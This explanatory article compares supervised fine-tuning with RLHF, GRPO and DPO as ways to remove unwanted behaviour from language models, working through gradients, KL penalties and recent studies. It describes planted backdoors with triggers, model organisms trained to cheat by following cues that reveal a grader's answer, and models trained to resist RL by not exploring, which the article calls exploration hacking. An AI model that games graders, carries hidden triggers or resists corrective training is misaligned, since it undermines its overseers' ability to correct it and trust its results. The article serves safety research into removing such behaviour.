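# Does supervised fine-tuning remove unwanted behaviour better than reinforcement learning from human feedback?

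## What are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and what counts as removing a behaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to change a large language model's behaviour after its initial training. In SFT, developers give the model examples of good answers and train it to reproduce them. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score that stands in for human preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use both methods to make models helpful and to remove unwanted behaviour, such as invented facts, insults, flattery or deception. People disagree about which method removes unwanted behaviour better, partly because they mean different things by "RLHF" and by "remove".

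### Pretraining, post-training and policies

Every language model begins with pretraining. Developers run the model over a large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it may add more questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024) call this an objective mismatch, because pretraining fits the model to the statistics of text and the user wants something else. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to reduce this mismatch, including SFT and RLHF.

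In reinforcement learning (RL), a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An unwanted behaviour is a set of answers to which the policy gives too much probability on some set of prompts. The policy covers every prompt that anyone could type, but a test covers perhaps a few thousand, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

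### The SFT loss

SFT needs prompts with target answers, which people or (more often now) other models write. Training minimises minus the log-probability of the target, summed over its tokens:

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. Suppose a target has three tokens and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41, and most of it comes from the second token, which has the lowest probability. Training raises all three probabilities. The formula doesn't include the bad answer, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

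*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes SFT as imitation. Like other imitation methods, SFT depends heavily on the quality of its examples, and errors can compound once the model reaches a situation the examples don't cover.

### RLHF, step by step

Chaudhari and colleagues give humour as an example of a goal that is very hard to write down as a formula. Most people can still pick the funnier of two answers, and RLHF uses judgements of that kind. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The exact recipe is now outdated, but its steps still define RLHF.

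The team hired 40 contractors and began with SFT, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers (between four and nine, according to Lambert) to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

From the pairs the team trained a *reward model*, a language model with its output altered so that it returns a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The number has no natural unit. Only the gap between two answers matters, through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

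probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps fit the contractors' choices.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that score better than expected more likely and those that score worse less likely. The process then repeats with new answers. No one needs to read them, so human judgement reaches the model only through the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that a reward model trained on limited feedback assigns wrong scores to inputs unlike those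 in its training data. If the raters overlooked a behaviour, or never saw the prompts that elicit it, the reward model may not penalise it.

Given a flawed score and no restraint, training will find answers that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore includes a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises the average of

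r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

over prompts x and answers y that the current model samples. Here π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from just before the RL began, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

The policy that maximises the expression exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so it never reduces the probability of an answer the old policy could give to zero. If a good and a bad answer start out equally likely, no others are possible, and the good one scores one point higher, the new policy gives the bad answer 27% of the time at β = 1 and less than 1% of the time at β = 0.2. Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, and many recent ones for reasoning models drop the penalty altogether, as Lambert notes. Where developers keep the penalty, it holds the model near its starting point, which in a removal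 experiment is the model that misbehaves.

### GRPO, DPO and whose text the model learns from

PPO needs an extra network to estimate how good an answer to expect. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), an RL algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

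If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*DPO* (direct preference optimisation) starts from the same preference pairs as RLHF and aims at the same objective, KL penalty included, but it involves no RL. It turns the formula for the optimal policy around, so that the ratio of new to old probability takes the place of the reward, and trains on each pair directly:

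DPO loss = − log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The standard version needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Lambert reports that the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one's by more, which raises the total probability of answers outside the pair.

People often confuse the difference between SFT and RL with the difference between on-policy and off-policy training. Training is *on-policy* when the text comes from the current model, and *off-policy* when it comes from a human writer, a different model or an old version of the same model. RL of the kind in this debate is on-policy or close to it. Developers commonly take one to four steps on a batch of answers before sampling new ones, so some steps use text from a slightly older version of the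 model. DPO is off-policy by default. SFT usually is too, but it can also use the model's own text. In rejection sampling, developers have the model write perhaps ten to thirty answers per prompt, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and run ordinary SFT on them. An experiment that compares SFT on human-written answers with RL changes both the training method and the source of the text, so if RL does better, the on-policy text may be the reason.

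### Which stage does the work

According to Jiang and colleagues, developers usually use both methods, SFT first and then RL. SFT comes first because RL can only reinforce responses the model already writes at least some of the time. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, which leaves RL few useful answers to reinforce.

Training recipes have grown longer since the simple three-step pipeline of 2022. For Tülu 3, in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RL on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT, then RL, then SFT again on about 800,000 examples, and then a final round of RL. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes a newer pattern, in which a developer trains separate specialists by SFT and RL and then merges their skills into one model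 by further on-policy training, as DeepSeek did for V4 with more than ten specialists.

Choosing between SFT and RLHF is often a question of which stage of the training pipeline removes the behaviour. An RLHF model reported to behave better than an SFT model has nearly always had SFT as well. A behaviour removed at one stage also has to stay absent through all the later stages.

### Where the score comes from

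The score that RL needs can come from a rule or another language model instead of from people. A rule might, for instance, give 1 if the final number is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert and others call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model can score responses by following written instructions on how to judge them, an approach developers adopted largely because human preference data is expensive.

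Many of the studies cited in this debate take their reward from a rule or an AI judge rather than from human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. An exact rule catches every instance of the behaviour it tests for, while a tired rater comparing two long answers will miss some, so success with a rule probably overstates how well RLHF would work. Results with a rule can also understate it. If every sampled answer is bad, a rule that returns 0 or 1 gives GRPO nothing to learn from, whereas a reward model would still score some of the bad answers above others.

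### Model organisms

When a model misbehaves in ways nobody intended, developers may not know what triggers the behaviour or how often it occurs. After a fix, they cannot easily tell whether the behaviour is gone or their tests just didn't trigger it. Researchers therefore deliberately train some models to misbehave in a known way, so that they can try a remedy and check the result. They call these models *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

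Suppose researchers train a model to recommend one brand of paint whenever a question mentions a kitchen. The mention of a kitchen is the *trigger*, the feature of the input that the behaviour depends on. A planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a *backdoor*. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can test the model on questions with and without it, both before and after the remedy. An outsider who tested the model only on questions about gardens would find nothing wrong either time.

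Planting a behaviour makes the test less realistic, because a behaviour that researchers add in a short round of fine-tuning may be represented differently in the model from one that developed over pretraining or a long run of RL. The planted behaviour could be easier or harder to remove, and this could change how SFT and RL rank.

### Less often, for good, or gone

Suppose that developers now train the paint model to stop, and in tests it stops. This is *suppression*, meaning that the behaviour appears less often, whatever has happened inside the model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They described the improvement in toxicity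 as small and found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. GPT-3 had no post-training, while InstructGPT had both SFT and RLHF, so these comparisons don't show how much each method contributed. They also don't show how InstructGPT would behave after further training.

*Durability* is how far suppression survives later training. Most models change after their safety training, because developers add skills and customers fine-tune them on their own data. *Reactivation* is the return of a suppressed behaviour after such training, as when a customer trains the paint model on harmless questions about plumbing and the recommendations come back. A method could suppress a behaviour very well when first tested and still have poor durability.

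A much stronger claim is that the mechanism has gone, so that nothing in the parameters still links kitchens to the brand. The model might instead have kept the link and learned to withhold the recommendation on prompts like those in the remedial training. Researchers cannot tell which happened from test answers alone, because two sets of parameters can produce the same answers to every test prompt and different answers to other prompts. If the behaviour stays absent after later training, that is some evidence that the mechanism has gone, though the later training may simply not have affected it. Researchers can also measure how quickly the behaviour returns when they try to restore it, or examine the model's internal workings. Some argue that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, in which case suppression would be weak evidence of any deeper change.

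A behaviour counts as removed only if the model still works. A model that returns nothing never shows the unwanted behaviour, and neither does one that refuses every question on the topic, which is the likelier failure. Milder damage is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and called the loss an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some pretraining updates into the RL. A comparison of SFT with RL that reports only the rate of bad behaviour can therefore mislead, because the method that seems to remove more may simply have damaged the model more.

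## How does each method act on a behaviour the model already has?

A model with an unwanted behaviour rarely produces the good answer. This hardly matters for SFT, because developers supply the good answer, but RL can reinforce a good answer only after the model produces one. A small example, worked by hand, shows how large the difference is.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a safe one with probability s and an unwanted one with probability 1 − s. The model computes a raw score for each answer, called a *logit*, and converts the two logits into probabilities. Training changes each logit in proportion to its *gradient*, which is how fast the training objective improves as that logit rises. The gradient on the safe answer's logit therefore measures how strongly a training step pushes the model towards the safe answer.

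SFT on the safe answer raises log s, and its gradient is

SFT gradient = 1 − s

For RL, suppose that a rule gives the safe answer a reward of +1 and the unwanted one −1. The average reward is 2s − 1, and its gradient is

average RL gradient = 2s(1 − s)

If the model gives the safe answer 1% of the time, the SFT gradient is 0.99 and the RL gradient is about 0.02, fifty times smaller.

RL samples 99 unwanted answers here for every safe one, but penalising them has little effect. One safe sample pushes the safe logit up by 0.99, while one penalised unwanted sample pushes it up by only 0.01, because the probabilities hardly respond to the logits when one answer has nearly all the probability. Multiplying every reward by fifty would close the gap on this prompt, but it would also multiply the gradient on all the other prompts in the batch, including those where the model already behaves well half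 the time.

The gap widens quickly as the safe answer gets rarer. If training follows these gradients in small steps, RL needs about ten times as much training as SFT to raise the safe answer from s = 0.01 to 50%, and nearly 500 times as much from s = 0.0001. Above 50%, RL has the larger gradient (0.18 compared with 0.1 for SFT at s = 0.9), so it removes the last failures faster.

Jiang and colleagues explain the gap by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. The SFT gradient equals the RL gradient when the target answer earns a reward of one divided by its current probability and every other answer earns nothing. If the safe answer's probability s is 0.01, its reward is 100, which exactly offsets the model sampling it only 1% of the time.

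Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this hidden reward makes SFT generalise badly. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by that token's probability, and they report better results than ordinary SFT on mathematics, code and tasks with images. In the toy case, this change would cut the SFT gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning could be much worse than ordinary SFT at removing an entrenched habit.

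### Vanishing gradients in real models

The toy case is an instance of a general result. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected RL gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's answers barely vary. This holds whatever the average reward is, so a model whose answers are all equally bad learns almost nothing from that prompt. They name two common situations where this happens, one where training is meant to reverse an existing behaviour and one where the task looks unlike the pretraining text. The SFT gradient, by contrast, approaches zero only when the model already fits the target answers.

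In their cleanest experiment, which resembles the toy case, they trained small classifiers to spread their probability over certain labels for each input. They then gave a reward of +1 for one correct label and −1 for all others. For some inputs, they chose a correct label that the first round of training had left out. With so few labels, they could compute the RL gradient exactly, so unlucky sampling could not explain a failure. RL still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while SFT reached one quickly.

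Razin and colleagues also tested language models on seven text-generation datasets, three of which contained many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied. On one of these three, a set of questions about stories, RL alone reached an average test reward of 0.12, against 0.54 for SFT followed by RL. A higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all failed to close the gap. After SFT on just 1% of the labelled examples, for 40% of the usual steps, RL reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

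The language models were GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The proof doesn't depend on model size, but a larger model may well give the good answer more often to begin with.

### GRPO gets a rare signal, not a weak one

The RL gradient above is an average over all the answers that the model might give. In practice an algorithm sees only a few samples. GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those with at least one safe and one unwanted answer. For a group of n answers, the chance of that is

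1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

For s = 0.01 and groups of eight this is about 7.7%, so roughly twelve groups in every thirteen are wasted.

A mixed group will nearly always hold one safe answer and seven unwanted ones. The mean reward is then −0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.66, which gives the safe answer an advantage of +2.65 and each unwanted answer −0.38. Averaged over the eight answers, the push on the safe logit is 0.33, a third of the SFT push. If we include the groups that produce no push, the average falls to about 0.026, close to the 0.02 of the plain RL gradient, but it comes as one substantial push after a dozen groups with none.

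| Probability of the safe answer | SFT gradient | Average RL gradient | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 57% |

Developers can compensate for a rare signal by sampling more answers per prompt. With 64 answers instead of eight, 47% of groups are mixed at s = 0.01. Each update towards safe answers also makes the next safe sample more likely, and once s reaches 0.1, most groups of eight are mixed. At s = 0.0001, however, fewer than 1% of groups of 64 are mixed, and a few SFT examples are a much more efficient way to start.

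In RLHF, even a group of answers that are all unwanted usually changes the model, because a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Eight unwanted answers might score between −1.02 and −0.98. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so these tiny differences produce advantages as large as those from widely spread scores. The resulting change does not necessarily make the model safer. Training can gradually lead to acceptable answers if the raters preferred milder versions of the behaviour, but if they preferred better grammar, it improves the writing and leaves the behaviour in place.

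A low s can also be deliberate. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that models trained to avoid exploring resisted RL, while SFT on benign examples quickly restored the performance they had suppressed.

### How much a KL penalty leaves behind

Even if sampling goes well and RL finds the best policy under a KL penalty, that policy may still include the unwanted behaviour, because it only reweights the original model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). For two answers, RL divides the odds of the unwanted one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

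Suppose a model gives the unwanted answer 90% of the time, so the odds of that answer are 9 to 1. With rewards of +1 and −1, the reward gap is 2. At β = 1, RL divides the odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves them at about 1.2 to 1. About 55% of answers are still unwanted, and more training won't help, because this is the optimum for these rewards and this β. To get down to 1%, developers would have to lower β to about 0.29 or widen the reward gap to about 6.8.

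If both answers earn the same reward, the odds don't change and 90% of answers stay unwanted, whatever β is. This happens when raters can't spot the behaviour, as with an invented fact that sounds right. The effect is similar if the prompts that trigger the behaviour never appear in training, since the reward then never applies to it.

SFT sets no such lower limit on the unwanted answer's probability. Its loss on this prompt reaches zero only when that probability does, though developers who stop training early will leave some of that probability in place. Like RLHF, SFT gets no training signal from prompts that its training data doesn't cover.

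### The case for RL

The toy case makes SFT look better than it is, for two reasons. It assumes that someone has already written the right answer, and it has only one unwanted answer, whose probability must fall as the safe one's rises. A real model has an enormous number of possible answers, many of them unwanted in slightly different ways. SFT raises the probability of the wording in its examples and lowers the probability of everything else, good and bad.

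RL trains on the model's own mistakes. For example, a model might begin a medical answer sensibly and then invent a study to support it. Well-written example answers contain no invented studies, so SFT on them never shows the model what to do when it has half-written one. RL samples such answers and gives them low scores. If the model sometimes stops and corrects itself, RL can reinforce the correction.

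RL also works when nobody can write a perfect answer. Razin and colleagues point out that some preferences, such as less toxicity or bias, are hard to express as target answers. Penalising a bad answer only requires recognising it. Jiang and colleagues describe work on reasoning in which penalties for wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, often matched or beat ordinary RL. The probability taken from the wrong answers went to plausible alternatives. This depends on the model having such alternatives, so a low s is a problem here too.

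### Does RL generalise better?

A third argument is that what a model learns through RL carries over to new situations and what it learns through SFT doesn't. This argument is popular largely because of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, with rewards from an automatic checker. One was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city, given as compass directions in training and as "left" and "right" in the test.

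| Test on the unseen rule, text only | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

RL improved performance only modestly, and most of the difference between the methods came from a sharp drop in performance after SFT. Chu and colleagues also found that RL failed completely without some SFT first, because the base model's responses were so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to score.

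The study's most relevant result for removing a behaviour gets less attention. When RL started from a model that had been through too much SFT, it could not restore performance on the unseen rule, and the model kept applying the old one. The unseen rule by definition never appeared in training, so the reward never penalised the model for applying the old one.

Later work has mostly gone against the slogan. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the prompts in the SFT data and added worked reasoning to the answers, and SFT then matched or beat their RL baselines. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute some of the earlier failures to stopping training too soon. They trained models on mathematics with long worked reasoning and tested them on other subjects, where scores often dipped early and then rose above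 their starting level over eight passes through the data. Weak models, and models trained on poor-quality solutions, did not show the same benefit.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. Their RL run sampled eight answers per prompt, while the usual SFT set has one. RL on mathematics raised the average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per prompt scored lower. SFT came close once it had as many correct answers as RL had sampled, about 39,000. It matched RL when the researchers added about 98,000 answers with wrong results, and did better than RL with the right mixture of sources.

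This is good evidence that SFT can generalise, but it applies poorly to removing a behaviour. The best mixture took 90% of its answers from a model that had already been through RL, so SFT was partly copying the results of RL. Imitating wrong answers in mathematics probably helped because they can still contain useful steps. When the wrong answer is the unwanted behaviour, imitating it teaches the model that behaviour.

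None of these comparisons used human feedback or tried to remove a harmful behaviour. They give little reason to think that RL inherently generalises better, but fairly good reason to think that SFT on a narrow set of examples generalises badly.

### Forgetting less may mean keeping the habit

RL is also reputed to do less damage to the model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same score on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them as it improved performance on the new task.

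Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many policies solve a new task equally well, and RL tends to end up at the one closest to where it started. Suppose the safe answer in the toy case can be either a refusal or a helpful alternative, and both earn full reward. The original model gives the unwanted answer 90% of the time, refuses 8% of the time and helps 2% of the time. In the idealised version of RL they analyse, the model ends up refusing 80% of the time and helping 20%, which preserves the original four-to-one ratio. After SFT on examples that always help, the model helps 100% of the time. Both methods remove the behaviour, but the KL divergence from the original model is 2.3 for RL and 3.9 for SFT.

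The source of the training text seems to affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, training models on their own outputs (on-policy) or on text from elsewhere (off-policy), each with and without penalties for wrong answers. Models trained on-policy forgot less, and the penalties made little difference. In a small image-recognition task, they could identify the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

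In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from RL usually changed little. SFT on answers from the original model still caused a good deal of forgetting, but SFT on new answers generated by the current model at the start of each pass caused much less.

Disturbing less of the model helps when its old behaviour is worth keeping, but it may also leave more of an unwanted habit in place. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats RL with a KL penalty as training towards a target that explicitly retains the old behaviour, whereas SFT loses it unless developers mix old examples into the data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL preserved more of the original circuits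 (groups of components that carry out a particular computation) than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

This worry applies only to prompts that weren't used in training, because on the training prompts the reward acts against the habit directly. Suppose a model flatters people about their poems and their business plans, and developers use RL to discourage flattery about poems only. If going from poems to business plans is like going from the old card rule to the new one, the results of Chu and colleagues suggest that the honesty will carry over. If business plans are more like an unrelated skill, the results of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the flattery will survive. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen. Neither team tested an unwanted behaviour, so applying their results to one is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

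The forgetting that SFT causes is not much of an argument for using SFT to remove unwanted behaviour, because it can remove good behaviour just as easily. Ren and colleagues found that their models became more likely to produce harmful content after SFT on mathematics alone.

RL may change existing behaviour more than these studies suggest. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of newer and less familiar tasks, and the models trained with RL also forgot earlier tasks. They trace this to the KL penalty, which measures change only on the current task's prompts and so does little to preserve behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments, the penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without reducing forgetting. RL on poems might therefore increase or reduce the flattery about business plans, and developers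 who want to remove it would do better to include business plans in the training set.

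## Which method works better when the behaviour is known and can be targeted?

Removal should be easiest when developers know what the behaviour is and what triggers it, and can write the right answer themselves. The gradients in the previous section suggest that SFT should do well here, because it doesn't depend on the model producing a good answer. Two sets of experiments have tested this directly. SFT removed most of the behaviour in both, while ordinary RL did about as well in some runs and failed completely in others.

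### An early argument for SFT

Parmar and Govindarajulu (2025), in *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models*, argue that RL is a poor way to make a model harmless. They blame it for faults in DeepSeek's R1, including harmful answers that still satisfy the reward, answers that mix English and Chinese, and poor handling of harmful requests unlike those in training. They argue that SFT gives developers direct control, costs less and, if the examples are varied enough, generalises better.

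The paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites a 2023 paper for its claim that R1 often gamed its reward, but DeepSeek released R1 more than a year after that paper. R1 also went through alternating rounds of SFT and RL, so a fault in the finished model could come from either method. Parmar and Govindarajulu conclude that developers should combine the two, with SFT as the base and RL for refinement. Their paper is a reasonable list of what can go wrong with RL, but it gives no evidence that SFT removes unwanted behaviour better than RL.

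### Three planted habits and five remedies

In an unfinished technical report posted online in 2026, researchers ran a direct comparison on three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B). They planted three habits, one at a time, each of which was to pick whichever answer a cue in the prompt pointed to. The cue was a snippet of Python that seemed to reveal the grader's answer, a block of metadata containing an answer, or the opinion of a made-up authority. They planted each habit by SFT on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Afterwards the models followed the cue on at least 98.5% of held-out questions.

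They then tried to remove each habit with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO or SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from a teacher version of itself. The prompts still contained the cues, but training now favoured the correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of cue-following fell, as a range across the three habits.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
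|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–1 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–2 |
| SDFT | 0–8 | 11–70 | not tested |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |

SFT removed an average of 83% of the habit across the nine combinations of model and habit. GRPO and PPO together averaged 13%, but few individual runs were close to that average. On Llama with the grader snippet, GRPO removed 82% of the habit in one run, 77% in another and nothing in a third. PPO's best run, on Llama with metadata, removed 98%. Neither algorithm had any effect on any model's habit of deferring to an authority.

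In a control comparison, models still followed the cue 26% to 34% of the time after SFT, but models that had never been given the habit did so 33% to 44% of the time.

### Zero-variance collapse

RL failed because every answer the model sampled followed the cue. According to the training logs, no answer had a non-zero advantage at any step of any failed run. The researchers call this *zero-variance collapse*. It is the extreme case of the mixed-group calculation in the previous section, in which good answers are so rare that no mixed group ever appears.

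A KL penalty doesn't help when all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the penalty is then the only part of the training objective that still has an effect, and here it can only keep the policy where it is.

Making the sampling more random didn't help much either. The researchers drew eight answers to each of 30 prompts at several *temperatures*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely as it rises. Qwen followed the cue every time, even at a temperature of 2. Two versions of the Llama organism, trained with different random seeds, followed it every time at temperatures up to 1. At 2, they departed from it on two or three prompts.

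The Llama versions looked almost identical on this test, yet GRPO removed most of the grader habit from one and none from the other. Luck could explain the difference. If a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 samples and a training run draws 16,000 samples, about one run in five would never produce a right answer. In the other runs, a single right answer makes the next one slightly more likely, and right answers may eventually become common. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits how heavily the results depend on the random seed.

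It also fits the strangest result in the report. At a temperature of 1.5, GRPO removed the metadata habit entirely with groups of eight, but not at all with groups of 16. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the signal, but the difference looks more like chance. By the formulas in the previous section, going from eight samples to 16 weakens the push from each mixed group by only about a quarter and nearly doubles the number of mixed groups, so larger groups should have helped.

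Developers can easily miss this kind of failure. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing. Developers can catch the problem by recording how many groups are mixed, which they can do before training begins by sampling several answers to each prompt.

### The puzzling failure of DPO

DPO failed in eight of the nine combinations. This is surprising because DPO, like SFT, trains on supplied correct answers, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. The researchers attribute the failures to what they call margin saturation, where the DPO loss can become very small while the bad answer is still more likely than the correct one.

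Suppose the model gives the correct answer one time in a million, and DPO raises this to one in ten thousand. The correct answer is now 100 times as likely, so with β = 1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01 and training almost stops. The model still gives the bad answer 99.99% of the time. SFT on the same correct answer would have a loss of 9.2 at this point and would still make large updates.

This explains failures at large β better than failures at small β. At β = 0.01, the same change would lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, so training should keep changing the model. The researchers tried 36 combinations of β, training length, model and habit, including β = 0.01, and the best removed 0.6% of the habit.

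There may also have been a technical fault in the DPO runs on the 20-billion-parameter model. The reported loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss can never be negative, so either the researchers used a different loss or something went wrong. DPO's one success was on the same model, where it cut the use of metadata from 99% to 31%. A further round of DPO on other questions raised it back to 90.5%.

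*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives a reason not to dismiss DPO. It covers another behaviour that developers can target, answering from the text in the prompt. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DPO produced the largest gains and came close to a perfect score on questions like those in its training data. SFT produced moderate gains and GRPO small ones. GRPO improved the measure it was rewarded for, which suggests the reward was a poor match for the behaviour, a different problem from zero-variance collapse. Most models already use the text in the prompt at least some of the time, so DPO probably had a weaker tendency to overcome.

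### How much depends on the set-up

The researchers acknowledge that their test was favourable to SFT. They knew exactly what they had planted, and they drew the exam questions for planting and removal from the same pool of 2,000, with the same cues but corrected answers for removal. SFT only had to overwrite particular answers to familiar questions. The test used new questions with the same cues, so the 83% result provides little evidence of how the models would respond to a hint in some other form.

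Before planting, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the grader snippet 91.5% of the time, the metadata 88.5% of the time and the authority 98% of the time. Planting added between 2 and 10.5 percentage points. SFT then reduced all three rates to around 10%, so it mostly removed behaviour the model already had. This arguably makes the result more realistic, since the behaviour came from the model's original training, but it also makes it harder to treat GPT-OSS-20B as a model organism with a known, planted fault.

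GRPO's failures on Qwen with the grader snippet and with metadata come from one run each. Given how much the Llama results varied between seeds, a score of zero from one run is weak evidence that GRPO can't work in those settings. SFT's results were much more consistent, at 62% or higher in every combination.

### A second test, with more varied cues

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a more varied organism. An earlier draft, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, is on the same website as the unfinished report, so the two tests probably don't come from independent groups.

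They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 2,000 training questions, 1,600 began with a cue that named a wrong answer. The cues were grader code, metadata, expert opinions or system notes, each worded in many ways. The training answers to these questions began with ordinary reasoning, followed by a passage about noticing the cue and deciding to follow it. The answers then returned to the problem as if the cue had not come up, and gave the planted wrong answer. The other 400 questions had no cue and kept their original worked answers.

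The team used 1,000 new questions, all with cues, for the removal stage. SFT trained the model on sound reasoning followed by the correct answer. GRPO sampled four answers per question and gave +1 for the correct option, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else, with no KL penalty. This reward is a fixed rule, so the experiment does not test human feedback.

The team gave each model 200 held-out questions, with and without a cue. The main measure, the *exploit rate*, is the share of questions on which the model switches to the planted answer when the cue is present, counting only questions it gets right without the cue. "Clean accuracy" in the table is the share of questions it gets right without the cue. PEARL is the team's own method, described below.

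| | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B: clean accuracy | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
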